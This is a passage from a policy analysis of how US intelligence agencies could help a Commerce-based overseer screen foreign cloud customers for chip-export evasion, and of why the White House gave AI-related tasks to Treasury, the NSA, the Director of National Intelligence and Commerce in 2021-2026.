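For quicker help, Chung proposes that the CIA, the NSA, OIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, lend BIS about ten people who already work on computing power and smuggling. The agencies' heads could agree to this in memoranda of understanding, without a new law or budget. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would lend secure rooms and computer networks until BIS had enough of its own.

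The detailees could work in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. The government created it to improve export control enforcement, but Chung thinks it now does little more than stop agencies from interfering with each other's cases. He would add a joint team there to vet foreign companies, choose targets and work with the AI testers at NIST.

Ten detailees could not check every licence application, because BIS processes about 38,000 a year, or 3,800 for each of them. Cloud customers might be easier to check if providers' own checks first reduced the number. In the earlier invented example, a test for suspicious patterns flagged 1,071 customers, or about two a week for each of ten detailees.

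A detailee's contacts may be more useful than the extra labor. Someone who has spent eight years at the NSA knows which office watches the institute and can probably get an answer by phone. She can't release the NSA's report on her own authority, but she can tell the overseer which wording the agency is likely to approve.

Chung also wants the joint team to use what the agencies know about real smugglers to look for ways around the rules. For a cloud overseer, the team could design a front company that would pass a provider's checks. If a Delaware shell company with an American nominee got through every time, the overseer could rewrite the verification rule without revealing which secret reports had suggested the test. This avoids many of the problems with tear lines and court records, because nobody has to accuse a particular customer.

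Detailees might also help the overseer work with foreign governments. Chung argues that some governments share more through intelligence channels than they would in public because they fear a political or economic backlash. Singapore complained that it got little help from Washington on Megaspeed. A team that included intelligence officers could perhaps have prepared a version of the reporting for the Singapore police, if the agencies that owned the reporting had agreed.

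The law already allows such loans. *Detail of individuals from intelligence community to Department of Commerce*, a section of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in December 2023, lets the Director of National Intelligence advertise positions at BIS and arrange for civilian intelligence staff to fill them. The Director must ensure that these staff know about particular countries, including China and Russia, and about subjects such as illicit procurement and communications technology. But the law sets no minimum number of staff and provides no money. It also excludes the many NSA staff who are in uniform, because it covers only civilians.

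It is unclear how far the Director has used this power. The Washington Times (2024) reported in May that the IC and Commerce were already sharing staff, but cited the new law, which permits staff details without requiring them. Sixteen months later, Chung was still asking for a small first group. A few people may have moved in the meantime, but probably not the regular team he wants.

### The pilot and the AI Action Plan

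A year before it passed the law on detailees, Congress required ODNI, in section 6311 of the fiscal 2023 intelligence authorization act, to run a pilot to help decide whether the intelligence agencies should give Commerce more support with export controls and investment screening. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote the provision, according to The Washington Times (2024). In January 2024 an ODNI spokesperson told the newspaper that the pilot was continuing and had produced no final determination.

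The pilot was due to last three years from fiscal 2023, so it should have ended by September 2025. No result appears to be public. ODNI may have reported to Congress in secret, or the work may have dwindled when the administration changed. In September 2025, Chung was still complaining that BIS received intelligence irregularly, which suggests that the pilot had not produced a regular supply.

Even a published result might have contained little about secret reports. *OSINT FY23 National Defense Authorization Act*, by Authentic8, which sells online research tools, explains that section 6311 also covered Homeland Security and concerned the value of open-source information. Such information would still be useful to a cloud overseer. Intelligence agencies buy licences for commercial databases, some of which trace company owners, and a regulator could borrow access to a database more easily than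 it could borrow an intelligence officer. In 2023 the Senate intelligence committee proposed a review of these licences, including how many Commerce held and whether the government should buy them for all agencies at once.

The White House took up the idea of closer cooperation in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises the clause as telling Commerce to work with the IC to follow new technology and identify points where chips might be diverted. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) quotes the plan's aim of "full coverage" of the countries or regions involved. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* adds that Commerce and the IC would cooperate on enforcement where the risk of diversion was high.

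The clause covers chips that end up in the wrong country. A customer who rents processors in Virginia does not divert any chips, so the clause gives a cloud overseer little to rely on. Chung also complains that the plan lacks details on how the cooperation should work.

Little has happened in public since. In November 2025, four months after the plan, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to direct the administration to set up an "integrated intelligence unit embedded at BIS", with analysts from the IC, so it presumably thought BIS did not already have one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found a stronger focus on enforcement at BIS by mid-2026, but also high staff turnover and disruption from a long government shutdown. The extra staff BIS requested to generate leads would be its own employees rather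 than analysts on loan from the IC. The agencies could have set up a joint team without announcing it, although an administration keen to show progress on chip smuggling would have had reason to mention one.

The commission's proposal is unusual because it also covers cloud customers. Companies from countries such as China that want the most powerful chips still legal to export would have to rent them through the cloud. The cloud companies would have to verify these customers and report suspected military use or spying to BIS. BIS would then have both the customer reports and the intelligence analysts, which is close to what an overseer needs.

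### Analysts outside the community

Commerce could also hire its own analysts without joining the IC. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposes a Techno-Economic Intelligence Unit in its memo *Modernizing the Department of Commerce for Strategic Competition*, but does not call for IC membership. The unit would act as a "primary bridge" between Commerce, the Defense Department and the IC, and form joint teams with them. It would also gather analysis now scattered across Commerce's bureaus and use commercial AI tools to look for likely violations in trade data.

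This unit could do much of an overseer's unclassified research, such as reading Chinese tender documents, comparing company registers and noticing that a dealer in industrial parts was renting a thousand processors. But it would depend on others for classified reports. That might not matter much if the joint teams met often, but if they met only twice a year, the unit would learn about the Singapore company long after its six-week job had finished.

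Senators Todd Young, Michael Bennet and Warner backed a different body, an Office of Global Competition Analysis. Young said he was open to an intelligence department at Commerce but called the office "a more modest approach" with a better chance of passing. The version in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), a bill from the intelligence committee, let the President decide where to put the office, though the Washington Times describes it as part of Commerce. White House officials would set its priorities, and an outside research centre would help run it, for $20 million in the first year. The office could make written requests for any agency's information, subject to the protection of secret sources.

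The office would study which countries lead in which technologies. Its studies might help an overseer decide which kinds of computing to worry about, and the bill asked for unclassified versions wherever practicable, so providers could read those. But the office was not designed to examine who owns a particular customer.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that the government already has 2.2 million workers in 436 departments. He suggested that lawmakers first find out why the existing offices had failed. GAO's audit of BIS gives some support to his objection. If licence reviewers can't find reports that BIS already holds, they could miss a new unit's reports too. A shared classified portal might do more good for less money. Thierer's advice works less well for cloud customers, because no existing office clearly has the job of looking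 for them.

Others would put the new analysts in one central body. ITIF's *To Do* (2017) called for a national industrial intelligence unit, ideally inside the National Intelligence Council, which writes the IC's joint assessments. More recently, an article in War on the Rocks proposed a National Economic Intelligence and Security Center, arguing that Treasury, BIS and the FBI each watch part of the problem and "no one sees the whole picture". The centre would collect and combine intelligence and issue warnings, but would have no enforcement powers. If the centre worked, any of the four candidates could ask it about a customer, so the choice of overseer would matter less.

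### An obligation to answer

Another provision of the Senate committee's 2023 bill, which received less attention, would have required the IC to answer Commerce's questions without moving any analysts. When the Secretary asked for analysis of a national-security matter relevant to the department's work, the Director of National Intelligence would have had to provide it "expeditiously". One IC office would have been responsible for supporting Commerce, so the department's officials would have known whom to contact.

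The bill also addressed the 2021 cloud order directly, and would have required routine assessments of how malicious actors use rented American infrastructure. The Director would have had to assess each "significant transaction" under the order and identify gaps in collection. But a transaction counted as significant only if it involved someone controlled or directed by a foreign adversary, or with other listed ties to one. When a front is well hidden, the overseer needs the IC to find that connection. The Secretary's general right to ask would have been more useful in the Singapore company's case, since it required no proof in advance.

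It is unclear whether Congress enacted these parts of the bill. Requiring an agency to answer also doesn't guarantee a good answer, because an agency with no interest in cloud customers could search its files briefly and truthfully reply that it had found nothing.

### Speed, cost and the risk of recall

The costs in the table are based on a round $250,000 a year per person for salary and overhead, and they exclude secure rooms and computers. The times are guesses.

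| Arrangement | Time to begin | Yearly cost | Influence over collection | If a lender recalls its people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New IC member at Commerce, about as large as OIA in 2008 | Two to four years | About $34 million | A regular voice, though a small one at first | It keeps its own staff |
| About ten detailees at BIS | Months | About $2.5 million, which the lenders may pay | Informal, through their home agencies | The work may stop |
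| Analysis unit outside the IC | One to two years | $20 million, if it cost as much as the proposed competition office | By request | It loses contacts but keeps most of its staff |

Borrowing is the quickest and cheapest way to begin. It is probably enough for checking names that providers have already flagged, which depends more on access to existing reports than on new collection. The case for membership is stronger if the overseer has to find customers whom no provider suspects, because someone then has to persuade the intelligence agencies to look for them.

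An overseer outside the IC could still influence collection through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified list that guides what the agencies collect and where they spend money. Chung points out that ODNI and the White House could add export enforcement to it as a national priority, and they could presumably do the same for cloud customers. But an outside overseer would need an ally in the White House to keep its priority on the list each time officials revised the framework, whereas an IC member could make the case itself.

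Borrowing staff has the same problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Detail of intelligence community personnel*, an agency can normally lend an officer for up to three years while continuing to pay them, though the loan can be extended. If the overseer borrowed ten officers for two years each, and each needed six months to learn how cloud providers work, it would have to replace five a year and would lose a quarter of each officer's time to training.

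An early recall of the detailees would do more damage. If a crisis began over Taiwan, the CIA would want its China analysts back just when the overseer most needed to know which Chinese front companies were renting American processors. The memorandum could require several months' notice, but an agency head in an emergency would probably ignore it. Having permanent staff work beside the detailees from the start would protect the overseer better, because it would keep some of their knowledge and a few of their contacts after they left.

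Chung also relies on ODNI for office space and networks. The Director announced staff cuts there a month before Chung's article appeared. The cuts may have freed some desks, but they also left fewer people to arrange the loans.

### What providers and their customers might do

Close ties to intelligence agencies also have drawbacks. Chung worries that companies will report less if they think those agencies will see what they file. A legal duty to verify customers would help because providers could not simply refuse, but they could still do the minimum. They would have to judge whether an unusual workload is worth reporting, and a cautious lawyer can usually find a reason not to report it.

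Chung proposes a firewall between companies' reports and intelligence staff. A cloud overseer would have to let some information through, because it has to compare customers' names with secret reports. One solution is for the intelligence team to give the compliance staff a list of names, and for the compliance staff to report only the matches. The compliance staff could send other names to the intelligence team only after a provider had flagged them or they had met written criteria. The intelligence agencies would never get the full customer list.

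Companies would have little reason to trust the firewall unless outsiders checked it. Chung suggests inspectors general or independent reviews. An inspector with access to the logs could publish how many names crossed it in each direction and how many searches broke the rules, without revealing any name. Chung also wants officials to stress that the agencies' job is to watch evasion networks abroad, not American companies' commercial work. That promise would be harder to keep for cloud providers, because the overseer wants their customer lists, which are commercial secrets.

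Foreign customers could leave because of the IC's involvement. In the earlier example, American providers had 100,000 foreign customers, of whom 100 were adversary-linked. If 1% of the legitimate customers left, providers would lose about 1,000 of them, ten times the number of adversary-linked customers. Some might move to providers whose records the overseer cannot see.

It is hard to say how many foreign customers would leave American cloud providers. American law has long allowed the NSA to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies, so customers who worry about American spying already had a reason to look elsewhere. The November 2026 rule also requires many data centres abroad that use American chips to check who owns their customers, which leaves large customers with fewer alternatives. A business in Jakarta might still react differently to news that its cloud regulator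 had joined the intelligence community. Ten detailees would carry less of this risk than a nineteenth intelligence agency, because few customers would ever hear of them.

### Records about Americans

Under the 2024 draft, providers' records would have covered American customers too. Intelligence agencies could use an overseer with power over those records to obtain information about Americans that they could not easily collect themselves. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the idea of making Commerce an intelligence agency "beyond baffling". He told The Washington Times that before Congress expanded any surveillance power, it should investigate how existing agencies had violated Americans' rights over the past fifty years. His model was the Church Committee, the Senate panel that examined intelligence abuses after Watergate.

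Supporters can reply that IC members work under tighter rules on this subject than most regulators do, including special procedures for information about US persons, and that the congressional intelligence committees supervise every member. On this view, membership would bring Commerce's analysts under controls that an informal unit might escape. But OIA went a long time without approved procedures of its own, which weakens the reply.

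The procedures would also not protect innocent foreign customers whom a screening test had wrongly flagged. An overseer could protect them with its own rules, such as deleting a name within 90 days if the search found nothing.

The 2023 Senate bill shows how easily Congress could combine better access with less accountability. If someone sued over an action under the cloud order, the government could have given the judge secret evidence, confidential bank reports and police information in private. The bill would also have exempted those cases from parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including rules on telling people that the government is using surveillance against them. A customer wrongly restricted because of a misread message might never have learned that the message existed.

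### What happened at Commerce

Commerce has already had an office that carried out security investigations with too little supervision. Its Investigations and Threat Management Service was supposed to protect the department, but in 2021 investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee described it as a "rogue, unaccountable police force without a clear mission". They found that Commerce employees had monitored the social media accounts of people who criticised how the government ran the census. In another case, the department questioned a Chinese-born employee for hours over alleged espionage. The employee was arrested, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. The service also reportedly watched and investigated people of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent without authorisation.

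Commerce closed the service, although officials immediately began to consider a replacement. The service's record suggests what can happen when an office chooses its own targets and nobody outside asks why. It doesn't show that BIS would misuse secret reports about cloud customers, because BIS did not run the service and the service did not belong to the IC. An overseer that looks for links to China would examine many people with Chinese names, often on weak evidence. Before opening a file on the Singapore company, an analyst should have to record more than the director's nationality, such as the payments from Hong Kong or the unexplained workload.

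Panikoff's supporters could argue that membership in the intelligence community would have prevented the scandal, because the intelligence committees would have been watching. Eddington could answer that the Church Committee had to investigate agencies that were already members. Both points seem fair. Supervision depends on someone reading the files, and a busy Senate committee may not read many from a new office at Commerce.

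Detailees would create a smaller version of the same problem. An NSA officer detailed to BIS would report to a supervisor at Commerce while her career remained at the NSA, and each agency's inspector general might expect the other to check her searches. The memorandum for her detail should therefore state whose rules on Americans' data she follows and which inspector general reviews her work.

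## How far have intelligence links decided who was given the task so far?

The White House's past choices should show whether it thought a cloud overseer needed close ties to the intelligence agencies. Since 2021, President Trump's two administrations have assigned four jobs related to the overseer's work: checking cloud customers, testing AI models for cyber abilities, coordinating AI policy, and writing the rule on remote access to chips. Intelligence officials got a leading role in the testing and the coordination, but neither job involves identifying customers.

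### The cloud order of January 2021

The 2021 order is the most direct evidence, because it assigned the customer checks themselves. Trump gave them to the Commerce Department, which had no office in the intelligence community (IC), rather than to Treasury, which had one and therefore had better access to intelligence. President Obama had declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015 and put Treasury in charge of freezing the attackers' property. The 2021 order extended that emergency, so Trump could also have added the customer checks to Treasury's existing work.

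The order requires Commerce to consult the Director of National Intelligence before it restricts anyone, although the Secretary can act against the Director's view. Even this weak requirement suggests that whoever drafted the order considered the need for intelligence and decided that Commerce could get it by asking.

Commerce's existing work probably explains the choice better than legal authority does, since the President could have delegated his emergency powers to either department. In May 2019 Trump had given Commerce the power to block purchases of foreign technology that threatened national security, and checking foreign users of American technology was a natural addition. This is an inference from the timing, because the order does not give a reason.

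### The classified tests of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the intelligence agencies a much larger role. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

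Commerce has a minor role. The three lead agencies must consult it, through NIST, when they design the process. But the NSA's director must consult CISA's director about the threshold and need not consult NIST, which runs the government's main AI testing centre.

The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a "significant institutional choice" because it puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian one, in the lead. That slightly overstates the NSA's position, since the order makes the three agencies jointly responsible for the process and reserves only the threshold for the NSA's director. The firm also points out that, because of the secrecy, developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold and cannot comment on the criteria as they usually could on a proposed federal rule.

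Access to intelligence could explain the NSA's role, because an agency that watches foreign hackers knows which abilities would help them most. Technical skill could explain it equally well, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect military ones, so it employs many people who understand software flaws. Intelligence agencies had also asked for a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The order doesn't say which of these considerations mattered.

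Neither explanation fits Treasury well. The order also directed it to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Treasury only has to consult the NSA and CISA, which know much more about the subject. Officials may have been worried about banks, or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may have had enough influence to win the job for his department, but both are guesses. The division of work was at least not a last-minute decision, since Politico had published a nearly identical draft on 22 May (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

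The June order is weak evidence about who should screen customers, because testing a model requires knowledge of attacks and software flaws, not of customers. The NSA might also know who directs the Singapore trading company, but the order does not use that knowledge.

The two jobs also require different powers. Developers take part in the model tests voluntarily, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. A cloud overseer would have to compel providers to keep records and close accounts. The White House could therefore consider the NSA suitable for the tests but unsuitable for the customer checks.

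### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from Commerce, Treasury or CISA.

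In the post, Trump asked the force to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. He did not mention any power to write rules, demand records or fine anyone. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. The force will also study how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has.

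*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) likewise reported that the force was concentrating on current law. Its leaders can still use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceiving consumers. But chairing the force would not let Clayton close a cloud account or refuse an export licence. It is unclear whether a formal order gives the force anything beyond what Trump announced.

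Trump may have put Clayton, the head of the IC, in charge of AI policy for his intelligence links or for his experience as a regulator. Clayton had been Director for only two months at the time. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes more than two decades at a law firm, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice, followed by posts as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he ran it.

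Trump may also have wanted someone he already trusted, since he had chosen Clayton for all three of Clayton's government posts. Gold quotes one person who called Clayton "hyper-competent and a problem-solver". The previous informal AI czar, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist and did not run an intelligence agency. If Trump thought the job required the head of an intelligence agency, he seems to have reached that view only recently.

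Whatever the reason for his appointment, Clayton could help a cloud overseer. The 2021 order already requires Commerce to consult him, and he could ask the intelligence agencies to look for front companies that rent processors. But as Director he could have done this without the new title, and his successor might not be interested.

### A rule that its own publisher disowned

When BIS released the rule on remote access to chips on 15 November 2026, its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called the way BIS distanced itself from the rule unprecedented and thought it might point to a breakdown in coordination between agencies. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*,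 which relays his comments from the South China Morning Post, adds that the 132-page rule itself went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Lawyers at WilmerHale also took the wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

The claim about who wrote the rule may be incomplete. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said that Commerce was completing the rule. Those sources and BIS could both be right if Commerce staff prepared an early version that Treasury and the NSC then rewrote. The rule amends BIS's own regulations in great detail, so someone at BIS probably helped.

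The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described work on a remote-access rule before the scandal broke over Megaspeed, the data-centre company that officials suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, so the scandal did not produce the idea. It probably did affect the timing. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* places the release in the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

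Better access to intelligence is a poor explanation for Treasury's role, because Commerce had seen the main secret report on Megaspeed. Curi and Caputo report that Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, drafted the memo that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received in May. As national security adviser, Rubio runs the NSC's staff, so the people behind the memo may also have helped direct the rule. The intelligence did not persuade Lutnick, but it may have persuaded those people to act.

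The disagreement seems to have been about what to do. When other officials warned Kessler about Megaspeed, he reportedly replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." Sources also told Curi and Caputo that, two days after the midterm elections, Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why the company was not on the Entity List. A Commerce spokesperson said this conversation did not take place.

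Bessent did not deny reports of tension when he discussed Megaspeed on television on 13 November (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He said his deputy had been pressing for a listing for months (Financial Express, *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*). He also said he was frustrated because Trump had made clear that China should not get any Nvidia chip above the A100 (Hindustan Times, *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*). Bessent was arguing that Commerce had failed to carry out the President's export policy, not that Treasury had better information.

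Three days later, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Trump was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion". Lutnick therefore had a reason to want other departments to take responsibility for the rule. BIS lawyers may also have doubted that it was legal, since the bureau had earlier asked Congress for new powers over remote access. Nobody at BIS appears to have explained the wording in public.

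Personal standing probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Bessent and the NSC had enough influence to get the rule issued. But Lutnick is an old friend of Trump's, and the White House said the President had "complete confidence" in him after some advisers complained about his handling of the matter. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, where senators could ask him who wrote the rule and why.

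### Who enforces the November rule

BIS issues the licences and will also monitor some shipments that don't need one. According to WilmerHale, suppliers can ship certain advanced chips without a licence to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but only if they send BIS detailed reports every month. Jones Day says that suppliers making a shipment that doesn't need a licence must warn the recipient that it will need a BIS licence if it later provides too much computing power to the restricted customers. Neither law firm describes any enforcement role for Treasury or the NSC.

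Legal authority is a good explanation here, because under the Export Control Reform Act the Secretary of Commerce carries out these controls on the President's behalf. Treasury could write an entire draft, but it still needed BIS to issue the rule and will need BIS to apply it. If Lutnick's officials dislike the rule, they could grant licences generously or investigate few violations.

Commerce's power is less absolute than Bessent's remark that "Commerce has the pen" suggests. According to Curi and Caputo, Commerce leads the Entity List committee but shares it with State, Defense and Energy, and Treasury takes part when appropriate. Under the committee's published rules, a majority can add a company, so the other departments could in principle have outvoted Commerce on Megaspeed. But Commerce's control of the committee's business and of what BIS publishes seems to have mattered more than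 its single vote.

### Comparing the explanations

The orders and the press release show who received each job but not why, so most of the judgements in the table are inferences. The main exceptions are BIS's legal role in enforcing the November rule and the dispute over export policy, which Trump and Bessent both discussed publicly.

| Explanation | Cloud order, 2021 | Model tests, June 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Remote-access rule |
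|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to intelligence | Unlikely, since Treasury had better access | Plausible for the NSA | Plausible, since Clayton heads the IC | Unlikely, since Commerce had the memo |
| Legal authority | Weak, since the President could choose | Weak, since the scheme is voluntary | Weak, since its known role is coordination | Strong for enforcement, weak for drafting |
| Technical skill | Plausible | Plausible for the NSA, weak for Treasury | Weak, since Clayton is a lawyer | Weak for Treasury |
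| Personal standing | No evidence | Possible for Treasury | Plausible | Plausible |
| Dispute over export policy | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Strong |

These cases don't count equally as evidence. For example, using invented probabilities, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the White House puts access to intelligence first when choosing an agency. If the White House would choose the NSA for model tests 80% of the time when access comes first and 70% of the time otherwise, the June order raises that chance to only about 53%. If it would give the customer checks to Commerce 10% of the time when access comes first and 40% of the time otherwise, the 2021 order lowers the chance from 50% to 20%.

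The 2021 order may deserve less weight because Trump signed it on the last full day of his first term, and since then most of the officials around him have changed and the White House has had time to reconsider. In 2026 it gave new AI work to Treasury, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, but there is no public sign that it tried to move the cloud customer checks to any of them. It may have been satisfied with Commerce, or it may have stopped thinking about the scheme, which still had no final rule when Trump returned to office.
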